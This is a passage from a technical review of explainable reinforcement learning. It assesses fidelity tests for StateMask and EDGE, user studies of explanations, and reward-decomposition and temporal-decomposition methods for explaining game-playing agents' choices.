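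Differences between the agents are also unlikely to explain the disagreement. The results differ in You-Shall-Not-Pass even though both teams took the runner from the same public collection, and they are almost the same in Pong, where the teams used different agents.

The way the teams used EDGE may matter more. Cheng and colleagues fitted their own EDGE models and ranked steps by the absolute value of their importance scores, which would move steps with large negative scores up the list. Guo and colleagues chose steps from winning episodes only. Cheng and colleagues say they followed the same method but don't describe how they combined the episodes. They also describe EDGE inconsistently. In the main text, they say it needs a new model for every episode, but in the supplement they call it a global method that explains episodes in negligible time. The standard version of EDGE is global.

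EDGE's fixed weights could explain why StateMask beats it, but not why EDGE did so much worse in Cheng and colleagues' experiment (−2.64) than in its own paper (−35.13). Until somebody reruns both procedures on the same recordings, Cheng and colleagues' result is weak evidence against EDGE, and the EDGE paper's result may not be easy to reproduce.

### Repairing the agent

An explanation that finds the step where an agent went wrong should help developers correct the mistake. Guo and colleagues replayed each lost episode 10 times with random actions at five consecutive critical steps. Whenever the agent won, they stored the states and actions from those steps in a look-up table. The patched agent uses the stored action when it reaches a state identical or almost identical to one in the table, and otherwise follows its original policy.

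This raised the win rate by 2.75 points in Pong, 2.91 in You-Shall-Not-Pass and 1.21 in Kick-And-Defend. With 20 replays per lost episode, the gains were 4.84, 3.01 and 4.02 points. With 30, the gain in Pong fell to 0.80. Guo and colleagues explain that a larger table also changes the agent's actions in games it would have won. A random action in the table may also have come before a win without causing it.

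Cheng and colleagues replaced the look-up table with further training that starts from the critical steps. With StateMask's explanations, this raised the win rate by 1.87 points in Pong, 2.42 in You-Shall-Not-Pass, 2.40 in Connect 4 and 0.47 in DouDizhu. In the main tests of both papers, no win rate rose by more than about 3 points.

Gains this small are hard to judge. Over 500 games, one win adds 0.2 points. With EDGE's explanations, further training in You-Shall-Not-Pass produced a gain of 0.07 points with a standard deviation of 0.12, as would happen if two of the three repetitions gained nothing and the third gained one win. Several other results in the table have the same standard deviation. Independent sets of 500 games would normally differ by several wins, so the repetitions probably shared most of their starting conditions. The small standard deviations are therefore not good evidence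 that the gains would hold in other games.

Cheng and colleagues also tried the look-up table in two games. In Kick-And-Defend, it produced no gain with any of the four explanation methods. In You-Shall-Not-Pass, the gain was 0.75 points with steps ranked by value, 0.25 with StateMask's steps and zero with EDGE's, so the method with the best replay score did not produce the largest gain.

Weak agents improved much more. The half-trained Breakthrough agent's win rate rose by 69.0 points after further training from StateMask's steps, by 68.4 with EDGE's steps and by 65.8 with steps ranked by value. These gains are so similar that most of the improvement probably came from the extra training rather than the choice of steps. In Connect 4, the gains ranged from 24.8 points with EDGE to 37.6 with StateMask, so the choice of steps may have mattered more there. RICE later added random restarts as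 a comparison, which separates the two effects better.

The most impressive repair was to a runner that fell over whenever its opponent did. Guo and colleagues hid the opponent at the steps EDGE had marked in lost games, which raised the runner's win rate by 35.3 points. Using the steps marked by the other four methods raised it by 8.5 to 25.4 points. This test changes what the agent sees instead of replacing its actions with noise, and the differences are large enough to be convincing. A control that hid the opponent at random steps would make the test stronger.

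### What random actions can show

A random action tests the agent's choice against chance, but it may also put the agent in a state that its training didn't cover. In the replay test, the agent regains control only after a whole run of random actions and has to continue from the state they lead to.

In the robot games, each action is a list of 17 numbers that control the robot's body, and replacing them with random values for a few steps could make the robot fall almost anywhere on the field. The reward would then drop even at a moment when the runner had several equally good routes past the blocker. The drop would show that the robot needs to keep its balance, but not that it made an important decision at that moment. A better test of the decision would replace each action with the agent's second choice or with another competent agent's choice.

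This test is also a problematic way to compare StateMask with other methods, because StateMask trains for something close to what the test measures. StateMask learns where random actions do little harm, and the replay test checks whether random actions do more harm elsewhere. EDGE learns only from recordings and gets no data on the effects of random actions, so StateMask's higher score is partly a result of this difference in training.

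The test is only partly circular. It could reveal that the mask failed to learn its task or kept many actions that make no difference. But StateMask and its test both use random actions as the comparison, so if that comparison is wrong for a particular question, the test would not reveal the problem. Good results on other tests would be more independent evidence.

### Explanations that look right

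StateMask's user study measured how well explanations matched people's intuition, rather than fidelity. Of the 41 people Cheng and colleagues recruited, 29% were experts in explainable reinforcement learning or had published on it, and 20% had never heard of it. They watched videos of Kick-And-Defend with critical steps highlighted by StateMask, EDGE, the lazy gap or a ranking by value, then chose the explanation that best matched their intuition. Most chose StateMask, 71% for a near-optimal agent and 59% for a weaker one. Cheng and colleagues concluded that StateMask helps people understand the agent better than the other methods do.

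The study supports a narrower conclusion, that StateMask's explanations are the most *plausible*, meaning they look right to people. Suppose a kicker scores only because its strange run-up confuses the keeper. A correct explanation would highlight the run-up, but people who expect the shot to be decisive might prefer one that highlights the shot. A plausible explanation can therefore have low fidelity when an agent has learned something unexpected, which is when people most need an explanation. People have little chance to notice the difference between plausibility and fidelity when the agent plays as they expect.

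*XRL-Bench* (2024), a benchmark for explainable reinforcement learning, also warns that relying too heavily on human judgements can shift the focus to how persuasive an explanation is, because people tend to favour simple explanations. It uses automatic measures of fidelity and stability instead, but these can also mislead, as EDGE's perfect stability score showed.

Another solution is to give people a task with a right answer. In *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, Gyevnar and Towers (2025) argue that ratings of confidence or understanding show only users' opinions, not whether an explanation helps with a given problem. They propose measuring what people can do with an explanation, such as debugging an agent or working alongside one. *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification* (2025) asks people to identify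 an agent's goal, which the researchers already know.

EDGE's user study included a task of this kind, in which participants had to pick the better of two runners. EDGE helped them little more than saliency maps did. In their statistical test, Guo and colleagues counted only participants who answered correctly and also said the explanation had helped. These were 7 of 15 with EDGE and 5 of 15 with saliency maps, a difference that chance could easily produce (p = 0.456). Participants clearly preferred EDGE, but their preference was a poor guide to how much it helped them with this task.

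### Other meanings of fidelity

An explanation can match the model that predicts an episode's return and still describe the agent badly, so a high fidelity score means little unless one knows which of the two it measures. Guo and colleagues separately measured how well each explanation matched its prediction model by keeping only the top-ranked steps of an episode and checking whether the model still predicted the right result. In You-Shall-Not-Pass, a saliency method did better than EDGE on this measure, but EDGE did better on the replay test.

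Other researchers use "fidelity" for different measurements. *Surrogate Fitness Metrics for Interpretable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses it to mean how well a set of demonstrations covers an agent's behaviour. Maliha and Hougen use it to mean how similarly several agents behave when they share the same masked states.

The most common alternative is to compare the agent's actions with those the explanation predicts. *xSRL* (2024) summarises an agent as a graph and measures how often the agent takes the action that the graph predicts. For one agent, this rate fell to 42.8% when an attacker interfered with the agent. An explanation that matches an agent in normal conditions may therefore fail in abnormal ones, when people may need it most.

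An agreement rate counts all states equally, although a mistake does far more harm in some states than in others. In *ReShap*, Qian, Guo and Zhao (2026) trained simple models to imitate agents and defined fidelity as the percentage of states in which the model and the agent choose the same action. For a DQN agent that lands a spacecraft, a decision tree agreed with the agent in 78% of states but earned only 45.6% of the agent's return. A logistic regression model agreed in 73% of states and earned 198.4% of the agent's return.

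Qian and colleagues therefore treat return as their main measure and agreement as a secondary one. This is reasonable if the goal is to replace the agent with a simpler model. But return is no better than agreement for measuring whether the model explains the agent, because a model that earns twice the agent's return is clearly not behaving like it. Perfect agreement can also be uninformative. In two Atari games, one of the agents took the same action at every step, and Qian and colleagues note that any model could match it trivially.

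They also asked 50 people to work out which action a decision tree would choose in a given state. The right answer is the tree's action, not the original agent's, so participants could get every answer right and still be wrong about the agent in states where the two would choose differently.

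## Splitting the expected return by kind of reward

A Q-value shows how much return an agent expects from an action, but not what that return consists of. In the key game from the first section, the 7.28 for taking the key combines the penalty for taking it, the reward for the coin and the possible reward for opening the door. Reward decomposition keeps these rewards separate, so an observer can see which of them makes the agent prefer one action to another.

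### Why the Q-value splits with the reward

The designer first chooses a set $C$ of reward types and has the environment report a separate reward $R_c$ for each type $c$. The types must add up to the ordinary reward:

$$R(s,a)=\sum_{c\in C}R_c(s,a)$$

The agent's task doesn't change, since it still tries to maximise the total. Now let $Q_c^{\pi}(s,a)$ be the expected return from rewards of type $c$ alone when the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$ and then follows its policy $\pi$. The average of a sum is the sum of the averages, so

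$$Q^{\pi}(s,a)=\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{k}\gamma^k\sum_{c}R_c(s_{t+k},a_{t+k})\Big]=\sum_{c}\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{k}\gamma^k R_c(s_{t+k},a_{t+k})\Big]=\sum_{c}Q_c^{\pi}(s,a)$$

This requires using the same policy for future actions in every term. In the key game, with a discount factor of 0.9, the Q-values in the hall split as follows.

| Action in the hall | Key | Coin | Door | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
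| Take the key | −1 | 1.8 | 6.48 | 7.28 |
| Leave it | 0 | 1.8 | 0 | 1.8 |
| Difference | −1 | 0 | +6.48 | +5.48 |

The agent takes the key for the sake of the door. It gets the coin either way, so the coin doesn't affect the choice.

### Comparing two actions

The bottom row of the table is a *reward difference explanation*, or RDX. Erwig, Fern and colleagues, in *Explaining Deep Adaptive Programs via Reward Decomposition*, introduced it in 2018. For two actions $a_1$ and $a_2$, it lists the difference for each reward type:

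$$\Delta_c(s,a_1,a_2)=Q_c(s,a_1)-Q_c(s,a_2)$$

A positive difference is a reason to prefer $a_1$, and a negative one is a reason to prefer $a_2$.

The list can get long. The agents that OpenAI trained to play the video game Dota 2, for instance, had more than ten types of reward. Erwig and colleagues therefore also looked for the fewest reasons that are enough to justify the choice. In 2019, Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues, in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition*, extended this idea to the reasons on the other side. Their *minimal sufficient explanation*, or MSX, consists of two sets. If $d$ is the combined size of all the negative differences, the first set is

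$$\text{MSX}^{+}=\arg\min_{M\subseteq C}|M|\quad\text{subject to}\quad\sum_{c\in M}\Delta_c(s,a_1,a_2)>d$$

One can find it by adding up the positive differences, starting with the largest, until the total exceeds $d$. The second set shows why every reason in the first is necessary. Let $v$ be the total of the first set without its smallest member. Then

$$\text{MSX}^{-}=\arg\min_{M\subseteq C}|M|\quad\text{subject to}\quad\sum_{c\in M}-\Delta_c(s,a_1,a_2)>v$$

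Suppose a delivery robot prefers the main street to an alley. The street scores better for avoiding pedestrians (+5), smooth paving (+3) and shade (+2), and worse for distance (−4), traffic lights (−1.5) and noise (−0.5). The disadvantages add up to 6. Pedestrians and paving together are worth 8, so they form the first set. Without the paving only 5 would remain, and distance and traffic lights together outweigh that, so they form the second set. The explanation leaves out shade and noise. (If an action is at least as good for every type, both papers treat the explanation as empty. Read literally, the formula would still ask for one positive reason, because an empty sum is not greater than zero.)

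An MSX shows that the agent's estimates favour an action, but the margin can be small. In a test by Erwig and colleagues, an agent collects fruit on a grid where lightning may strike and end the game. There is one reward type for each fruit's location and one for lightning. In one state, the agent prefers moving right to moving up. The disadvantages of moving right add up to 0.20, and its three largest advantages add up to 0.22. An error of just over 0.02 in these estimates could mean that the three advantages don't outweigh the disadvantages, although further advantages might still make right the better move. For most pairs of actions, the MSX needed only one reward type.

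### A published case

In *Causal State Distillation for Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, Lu, Zhao and colleagues (2024) give a complete calculation for the Atari game Gopher. The agent plays a farmer who protects carrots from a gopher. It gets a reward of 0.8 for hitting the gopher and 0.15 for filling in one of the gopher's holes. In the state they analyse, the agent moves left instead of choosing LEFTFIRE, which moves left and swings at the same time.

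| Action | Gopher | Ground | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| LEFT | 0.882 | 0.683 | 1.565 |
| LEFTFIRE | 0.486 | 0.730 | 1.216 |
| Difference | +0.396 | −0.047 | +0.349 |

The gopher component favours LEFT by 0.396, and the ground component counts against it by 0.047. The gopher component is therefore the only reason in the first set of the MSX, and the ground component is the only reason in the second.

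Lu and colleagues also suggest that the agent is running to the hole to hit the gopher and fill the hole in one blow. That fits the following frames, where the agent receives 0.95, the sum of the two rewards. But the table doesn't show that the agent planned this. With their discount factor of 0.95, a gain of 0.396 could mean that an immediate hit is about 50 percentage points more likely, or that a certain hit comes now instead of about 13 steps later. *Explaining an Agent's Future Beliefs through Temporally Decomposing Future Reward Estimators* (2024) points out that such explanations contrast sources of reward without showing when the agent expects each reward, and splits the return by time instead.

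### Whose future each part describes

An agent learns a part by moving its estimate towards the latest reward of that type plus the discounted estimate for the next state:

$$r_c+\gamma\,Q_c(s',a')$$

The method has to assume some next action $a'$, and that assumption determines whose behaviour the part predicts. Juozapaitis and colleagues compared three methods that differ only in how they choose $a'$.

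| Method | Assumed next action | What each part predicts |
|---|---|---|
| Hybrid Reward Architecture (HRA) | The best one for this reward type alone | The future of an agent that pursues only this reward |
| drSARSA | The one taken in training, including random ones | The future of the agent while it still explores |
| drQ | The one with the highest total over all types | The future of the trained agent |

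The difference matters whenever the agent can't collect every reward. Suppose the right-hand passage in the key game now holds a gem worth 2, and the hall has a side exit that ends the game with a reward of 8. Taking the key is still worth 7.28, because the agent can go through only one passage. This is less than 8, so the agent should leave by the exit. But HRA computes its coin part as if the agent will go left and its gem part as if the agent will go right. Each part adds 1.8, so the total for the key is 9.08 and the agent takes the key.

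van Seijen, Fatemi and colleagues (2017), in *Hybrid Reward Architecture for Reinforcement Learning*, did not design HRA to explain anything. They wanted faster learning, and each part is easier to learn if it depends on only a few features of the state. HRA scored above human level in Ms. Pac-Man. They acknowledge that acting on the summed values is generally not optimal. Well before that, in 2003, Russell and Zimdars, in *Q-Decomposition for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, had reported that learning each part by ordinary Q-learning leads to suboptimal behaviour overall, whereas learning each part from the actions actually taken does not.

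In a small grid world with treasure, gold, cliffs and a monster, Juozapaitis and colleagues could calculate the correct parts exactly. The parts learned by drQ and drSARSA almost matched them, while HRA's stayed far off. The HRA agent walked to the cell below the treasure and then pushed against a wall until the episode ended. Its parts explain this behavior. Taking the treasure ends the episode, so the gold part was higher for any action that delayed this, as if the agent would go back for the gold. The treasure part included the treasure reward as if the agent would still take it, but the agent did neither.

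HRA's parts are therefore wrong as forecasts of what the agent will receive. But the agent still adds them up to choose its action, so they correctly explain why it pushed against the wall. An observer can use them to find the fault in such an agent, but not to predict what it will achieve.

Checking that the parts add up does not detect every problem of this kind. Van Seijen and colleagues also calculated every part for an agent that acts at random. These parts add up exactly because they all assume the same policy. In a task where the agent collects fruit, acting on them worked better than acting on HRA's usual values. But they do not predict the return of the agent that uses them, because that agent does not act randomly.

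drSARSA has a milder version of the same defect. Its parts include the cost of the random actions that the agent took while it was learning, and the agent usually stops taking these after training. Juozapaitis and colleagues explain that reducing the random actions during training is no remedy, since an explanation also needs accurate values for the actions that the agent doesn't prefer. drQ avoids the problem, and they proved that its parts converge to the correct values if the method stores a separate value for every state and action and tries each pair infinitely often. The proof doesn't cover neural networks, for which they offer only experiments.

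### Finding faults in training

Developers can learn things from the parts that they would miss in the total. Juozapaitis and colleagues applied all three methods to Lunar Lander, where the agent fires a spacecraft's engines to land it on a pad. They split the reward into eight types, including crashing, landing, fuel and several *shaping rewards*, which are extra rewards that guide the agent towards good behaviour during training. HRA gave large positive values to types that can only be penalties, which had to be an error. The researchers traced it to the optimiser, which produced small positive values early in training that later updates amplified. They would probably not have found this error from the total.

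They were also surprised that the shaping rewards for speed and distance to the pad dominated the successful agents' decisions, even close to the ground, where they had expected crashing to matter most. This may not mean that the agents neglect crashes, because an RDX shows only how the expected rewards of two actions differ. If the spacecraft would land safely whether it fires the engine now or a moment later, the crash penalty cancels out, however much weight the agent gives it. Testing whether the agent neglects crashes would require looking at states where one of the actions leads to a crash.

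*Value Function Decomposition for Iterative Design of Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2022) uses decomposition mainly for diagnosis. Like drQ, it learns a value for each term of the reward, but it replaces the RDX with a measure of each term's influence. This measure is easier to use when actions are continuous quantities, such as steering angles, and easier to summarise over many states. *Explainable Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Extended Reality Codec Adaptation* (2024) applies the original RDX and MSX explanations to several agents that jointly adjust how a network encodes virtual- and augmented-reality video.

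In a survey of more than 250 papers, Saulières lists six groups of researchers who combine reward decomposition with another kind of explanation, including one that works on human-robot collaboration. Of the surveyed works that explain an action by its expected outcome, 16 describe future states and 10 describe future rewards, mostly through decomposition.

### Influence predictors

Splitting the reward with drQ requires building the agent in a particular way. In *Experiential Explanations for Reinforcement Learning*, Alabdulkarim, Singh and colleagues (2022) wanted explanations for people without technical knowledge that would work with any agent and wouldn't reduce its performance. In their example, a robot takes a detour around a wall, and a user asks why it didn't take the route that looks shorter. "Because the detour has a higher Q-value" would be true but useless. They want to explain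 instead that the other route passes close to stairs where the robot could fall. The user can then act on the explanation, for example by blocking off the stairs.

To produce it, they train an *influence predictor* for each source of reward $c$ while the agent itself is learning. The predictors see the agent's experience but have no effect on its actions. Each one learns

$$U_c(s_t,a_t)=|r^c_{t+1}|+\gamma\max_{a'}U_c(s_{t+1},a')$$

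When a user proposes a different action, the system simulates both routes, averages each influence along them and turns the differences into a sentence.

The formula has the same problem as HRA, since it calculates each prediction as if the next action will be the best one for that source alone. The absolute value also turns a penalty into a reward, so the predictor for the stairs estimates the return of an agent that is trying to fall down them. If falling counts as 1 and the discount factor is 0.9, its output is 1 for the step onto the stairs, 0.9 for a step that ends right beside them and 0.81 for one that ends a step further away. A trained agent that never steps onto the stairs receives no stairs penalty on either route, so a correct RDX would show no difference between the routes for stairs.

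An influence predictor thus measures how quickly the agent could reach something, not how much the agent expects to gain or lose from it. That may still be relevant to how the agent learned its route, because walking beside the stairs was dangerous while it was exploring at random, and training may have steered it away from them. But the robot might also have chosen the detour because it was faster, and the explanation would still include the stairs.

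Alabdulkarim and colleagues tested the predictors by subtracting the negative influences from the positive ones and checking whether the agent took the action with the highest result. The agent did so in 72% of cases, and in 83% of cases where at least one influence exceeded 0.1. Where the positive influence exceeded 0.2, the goal predictor alone matched the agent's choice every time, so the match in those states provides no evidence that danger affected the choice.

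Their user study had 81 participants, who watched an agent in a grid world and predicted whether it would go up or down. Objects of one colour were dangerous, but nobody told the participants which. The researchers assigned the dangerous colour only after the first prediction, so that everyone got it wrong and had something to learn. The table shows how many participants got both remaining predictions right.

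| What participants saw | Both predictions right |
|---|---|
| Experiential explanation | 85.7% |
| Average Q-values of the two routes | 66.7% |
| Map of the agent's values | 63.2% |
| No explanation | 55.0% |

Only the difference from no explanation was statistically significant. Participants also rated the experiential explanations easier to understand than the Q-values or the map.

The comparison favoured the new method in one respect, because its sentences named the dangerous objects ("the dangerous blue obstacles"), whereas participants had to work these out for themselves from the Q-values and the map. A sentence stating that blue squares cost a point might have helped just as much without any predictor. The study shows that people benefit from being told the sources of reward, but it doesn't show that influence predictors identify the right ones.

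### What people learn from reward bars

Other studies have shown people the parts of the Q-value directly, usually as a bar chart. Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals*, recruited 124 people who had never taken an AI course and did not study computer science. The participants watched an agent play a simple strategy game in which it had to attack one of four objects at each of 14 decision points. The agent had six types of reward, such as damage to an enemy fort or to a friendly one. One group saw reward bars, another saw saliency maps, a third saw both and a fourth saw only the game. Participants predicted each attack before seeing any explanation for it, and at the end they described how the agent made its decisions.

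The researchers scored these descriptions for accuracy. People who saw both kinds of explanation scored significantly higher than those who saw neither (p = 0.005), but neither kind alone led to a significant improvement. When the researchers pooled the groups, the two that saw reward bars did better than the two that didn't (p = 0.012). The evidence for saliency maps was weaker (p = 0.086).

Part of the advantage of reward bars may come from how the researchers introduced them. A quarter of the basic marks were for describing the agent's aim of maximising its score, and the researchers had told people in the tutorial that the bars were the AI's prediction of its future score. Of the 46 participants who mentioned this aim, 36 had seen the bars.

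A more convincing result is that the only eight participants who noticed a flaw in the agent had all seen its reward bars. The bars showed large expected losses from damage to friendly forts, even for many attacks on enemies, although the trained agent attacked friends only when it had no alternative. Anderson and colleagues called this "paranoia" and traced it to the training method, a version of drSARSA. During training the agent had sometimes attacked friends at random, and its estimates still included the resulting losses.

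Understanding the agent better did not reliably help people predict what it would do. At three decision points, people who saw both explanations did worst and those who saw neither did best. The group that saw both also took longer and ran out of time 17 times, compared with ten times for the other three groups combined. At another decision point, where the agent's health was decisive, everyone who saw only reward bars predicted wrongly. None of the six reward types represented the agent's health, so the bars could show its effect only indirectly.

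A single decision may also be a poor guide to what an agent generally prefers. In *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Septon, Huber and colleagues therefore combined reward bars with HIGHLIGHTS, which picks out states where the choice of action matters. They trained agents with different priorities and asked people to identify those priorities. In a driving task, for example, one agent got 8 points for keeping to the right-hand lane and 1 for speeding up, while another got the reverse. Participants saw either important states or frequent ones, with or without reward bars.

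The bars helped people identify the priorities in both the driving task and Pac-Man. HIGHLIGHTS helped only in Pac-Man, and it helped less than the bars did. The combination was most useful where an agent's preferences differed only slightly. The groups without bars watched short videos while the groups with bars saw still images, so the bars helped even without the information that movement provides.

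There are two reasons for caution. The researchers based the correct answers for Pac-Man on the agents' actions and Q-values over several games, and the bars show parts of those same Q-values. People who read the bars correctly would therefore tend to match those answers even if the Q-values misrepresented what the agent did. The agents also learned each part separately, as in HRA, so each bar showed what an agent could earn by pursuing one reward alone. That may be enough to rank an agent's priorities, but not to predict what it will collect.

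The Pac-Man study shows why people might want expected returns instead of a list of rewards. A normal pill was worth 1 point and the first blue ghost 20, but the agent trained on the unmodified rewards concentrated on pills because the maze is full of them.

### Who names the parts

Someone has to decide how to divide the reward into parts before training begins. Erwig and colleagues think this is often easy, since whoever writes a reward function has to consider the different ways of earning reward. That is plausible for a game with separate points for pills and ghosts. It is less clear how to divide the reward when a learned reward function outputs one score for a whole piece of behaviour.

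The choice also affects the explanation, because the same total can split in infinitely many ways. Suppose that in Gopher somebody adds 0.5 to the gopher part whenever the agent swings and subtracts 0.5 from the ground part. The total reward is the same, and so is the best behaviour. But if we ignore later swings, the gopher component now opposes LEFT by 0.104 and the ground component favours it by 0.453, which reverses the explanation. Nobody would choose such a split on purpose, but the example shows that correct arithmetic doesn't make the parts meaningful. (Embedded Self-Prediction, another design, also relies on people to choose the quantities, though these need not be rewards.)

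Lu and colleagues tried to have the agent learn the parts of the reward. Their method, R-Mask, receives only the total reward and the number of parts to look for. For each part, one network learns a mask that hides some features of the state, and another predicts a reward from what remains. The predictions must add up to the real reward. Further terms in the training objective push each mask to keep little information and to overlap little with the others. The agent then learns a Q-value for each predicted reward, assuming, as drQ does, that it will next take the action with the highest total Q-value. The Gopher figures above come from this method, so the researchers named the parts "gopher" and "ground" only after seeing which features the masks kept.

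In Gopher, the learned parts were close to the real ones. When the agent hit the gopher and filled a hole at the same time, R-Mask predicted rewards of 0.827 and 0.199, and the true rewards were 0.8 and 0.15. R-Mask did less well in a 4 × 4 grid with a treasure worth 2 and a monster worth −2, where the correct masks are known. Lu and colleagues consider a mask effective if its error is below 1, but R-Mask's error averaged 1.9. Q-Mask, a version that was given the separate rewards, had an average error of 0.5.

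The predicted rewards in this grid show the same ambiguity as the altered Gopher split. In one state, moving down reaches neither the treasure nor the monster, so both parts should be 0. R-Mask predicted 0.280 for the treasure and −0.262 for the monster. These errors nearly cancel, leaving a total of 0.018, so training on the total does little to correct them.

Lu and colleagues also measured how often the agent would choose the same action if it saw only the features that the masks let through. It did so 85% of the time in Gopher and 66% in Ms. Pac-Man. A simpler version, without the terms that encourage small, separate masks, reached 88% in Ms. Pac-Man, but its masks hid almost nothing, and they point out that a mask that hides nothing would score 100%. They did not run a user study, and they acknowledge that their reading of the masks is partly subjective.

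In Ms. Pac-Man, the masks for ghosts and energy pills often looked alike. Lu and colleagues suggest this is because Pac-Man can eat ghosts only after eating an energy pill, so the two rewards are hard to separate. Naming the parts by hand would not remove this difficulty. In their version of the game, an energy pill is worth 1 point and each ghost 5, so most of the value of eating the pill would appear under "ghosts". A viewer who looked at the bar for energy pills could conclude that the pill hardly mattered to the agent.

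## Predicting when rewards will come and what will lead to them

Two actions can have similar Q-values but lead to very different futures. In *Explaining an Agent's Future Beliefs through Temporally Decomposing Future Reward Estimators*, Towers, Du and colleagues give the example of a drone that can fly up to a treasure chest worth 4 points or down past four coins worth 1 point each. With a discount factor of 0.95, the Q-value is 3.26 for moving up and 3.52 for moving down. These Q-values don't show that the treasure comes only at the end of its path, while the coins come one after another.

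### Splitting the Q-value by time

Their method, *Temporal Reward Decomposition* (TRD), replaces each Q-value with a list of $N+1$ numbers. The first $N$ are the discounted rewards that the agent expects at each of the next $N$ steps, and the last covers everything after that:

$$\mathbf{q}(s,a)=\Big(\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r_t],\ \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r_{t+1}],\ \dots,\ \gamma^{N-1}\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r_{t+N-1}],\ \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{i=N}^{\infty}\gamma^{i}r_{t+i}\Big]\Big)$$

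Each expectation assumes the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$ and then follows its policy. With $N=4$, the drone's list is (0, 0, 0, 0, 3.26) for moving up and (0, 0.95, 0.90, 0.86, 0.81) for moving down. The drone prefers the coins only because they come sooner.

The list adds up to the Q-value for the same reason that the kinds of reward do, even when the rewards depend on one another. The proof separates the first reward from the rest, then the second, and so on:

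$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{i=0}^{\infty}\gamma^{i}r_{t+i}\Big]=\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r_t]+\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{i=1}^{\infty}\gamma^{i}r_{t+i}\Big]=\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r_t]+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r_{t+1}]+\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{i=2}^{\infty}\gamma^{i}r_{t+i}\Big]=\dots$$

After $N$ separations, the remaining sum is the last number in the list. One can't recover the list from the Q-value, because countless lists have the same total.

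To train a DQN agent this way, one enlarges the network's output and changes the training target. Suppose the agent receives reward $r$ and arrives in state $s'$, where $a'$ is the action with the highest total. A reward that is $i-1$ steps away from $s'$ is $i$ steps away from the state before it, so the target is the list for $s'$, discounted once and shifted by one place:

$$y_0=r,\qquad y_i=\gamma\,q_{i-1}(s',a')\ \ (1\le i\le N-1),\qquad y_N=\gamma\,\big(q_{N-1}(s',a')+q_N(s',a')\big)$$

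In the key game from the first section, with $N=2$ and a discount factor of 0.9, the list for going left with the key is (2, 7.2, 0). When the agent takes the key in the hall, it observes a reward of −1, so the target for taking the key is (−1, 0.9 × 2, 0.9 × (7.2 + 0)), or (−1, 1.8, 6.48). These add up to 7.28, as before.

The training error compares the two lists number by number. Towers and colleagues also tried comparing only the totals, but the network did not learn the correct list, as one would expect, since a list with all 7.28 points in the wrong place still has the right total. As in drQ, $a'$ is the action with the highest total, so the forecast describes the trained agent's future.

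Longer forecasts need more outputs, but TRD can reduce the number by grouping $w$ consecutive steps, so that 30 steps need six groups of five instead of 30 separate numbers. With $w=2$ and $N=2$, the drone's lists become (0, 0, 3.26) for moving up and (0.95, 1.76, 0.81) for moving down. An observer can't tell when a reward comes within its group. Grouping can also make the forecast partly describe what the agent used to do, because the target for the first group uses $w$ recorded rewards in a row, and an older version of the agent may have chosen the actions behind all but the first of them.

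### What the Atari forecasts showed

Towers and colleagues started from published DQN agents for Breakout, Space Invaders and Ms. Pac-Man. For each game, a new agent with TRD first learned from a million steps of stored experience while imitating the original agent's choices, then played for four million steps itself. The researchers trained agents three times for each of various settings of $N$ and $w$, and the new agents came close to the original scores in every case. In one training run with $N=25$, the new agents scored 399, 1,444 and 2,756 in the three games, against 387, 1,324 and 2,433 for the originals. These higher scores don't show that TRD improves play, because they come from a single run and the new agents had trained for longer.

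Training ran at 248 steps per second instead of 274, about 10% slower. Some of the slowdown came from consulting the original agent during training, which isn't part of TRD. The new agents' total Q-values were also close to the originals', but this doesn't establish whether a retrained agent can explain the one it replaced.

With $N=40$ and $w=1$, the forecasts showed rewards at regular intervals. In one Space Invaders state, the predicted rewards were eight or nine steps apart, which fits a game where the agent can shoot only periodically. The first two appeared as sharp peaks 6 and 15 steps ahead, and the fourth as a low hump between steps 30 and 40. In Ms. Pac-Man, the predicted rewards were about three steps apart, with clear peaks for the first 25 steps.

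Comparing the rewards an agent predicts over time for two actions can show whether a choice loses a reward or only delays it. In Seaquest, a submarine game, the difference in predicted rewards between firing and waiting had one positive spike and one negative spike, then vanished. The agent apparently expected that if it didn't fire now, it would fire a moment later and get the same reward. The Q-values alone would show a small advantage for firing, but not that waiting only delayed the reward.

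Towers and colleagues also produced a saliency map for a single future reward. In Breakout, the ball mattered more for the reward expected one step ahead, and the bricks for the one expected 40 steps ahead. This seems sensible, but in a state near the end of an episode the ball mattered more for the distant reward, and they could not explain the reversal.

An expected reward is easy to read as a probability when the reward can only be 0 or a fixed amount $c$, because it equals $c$ times the probability of receiving that amount. In the key game, an expected 8 points at the door means an 80% chance of 10. Atari DQN agents train on rewards clipped to lie between −1 and 1, so where no reward is negative, an expected reward of 0.7 means a 70% chance. Clipping also makes a ghost worth the same as a dot in Ms. Pac-Man, so the forecast shows when points will come but not how many. The forecast still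 matches what the agent learned to maximise, since it trained on the clipped rewards. In Pong, where the agent can also lose a point, an expected reward of 0 could mean that nothing will happen or that gaining and losing a point are equally likely.

Even a valid probability applies only to its own step. A forecast of 0.5 at step 23 and 0.5 at step 24 could mean that exactly one reward is certain to come, at one of the two steps. It could also mean that the two chances are independent, in which case the agent gets no reward at either step a quarter of the time.

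Towers and colleagues attribute the distant humps in the forecast partly to the occasional random actions in the agent's policy. But the training target assumes the best action at every later step, so these random actions shouldn't blur the forecast when $w=1$. Randomness in the game could blur it, and so could a network that gives similar-looking states the same average forecast.

Most people found the forecasts hard to use. *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*, a later study from largely the same group, gave 100 people 40-step forecasts from Ms. Pac-Man agents and asked which of four goals each agent was pursuing. They were right 34.9% of the time, when guessing would give 25%. Accuracy was 50.5% for an agent trained to lose a life quickly and averaged about 30% for the other three goals. The agent trained to lose a life was the only one with negative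 rewards, so people could recognise it from the sign alone. Accuracy was 53.0% with videos of the agent acting in a similar situation, and participants rated the forecasts the hardest to understand of the four kinds of explanation. The participants came from the general public, and a developer who knows the reward function might do better.

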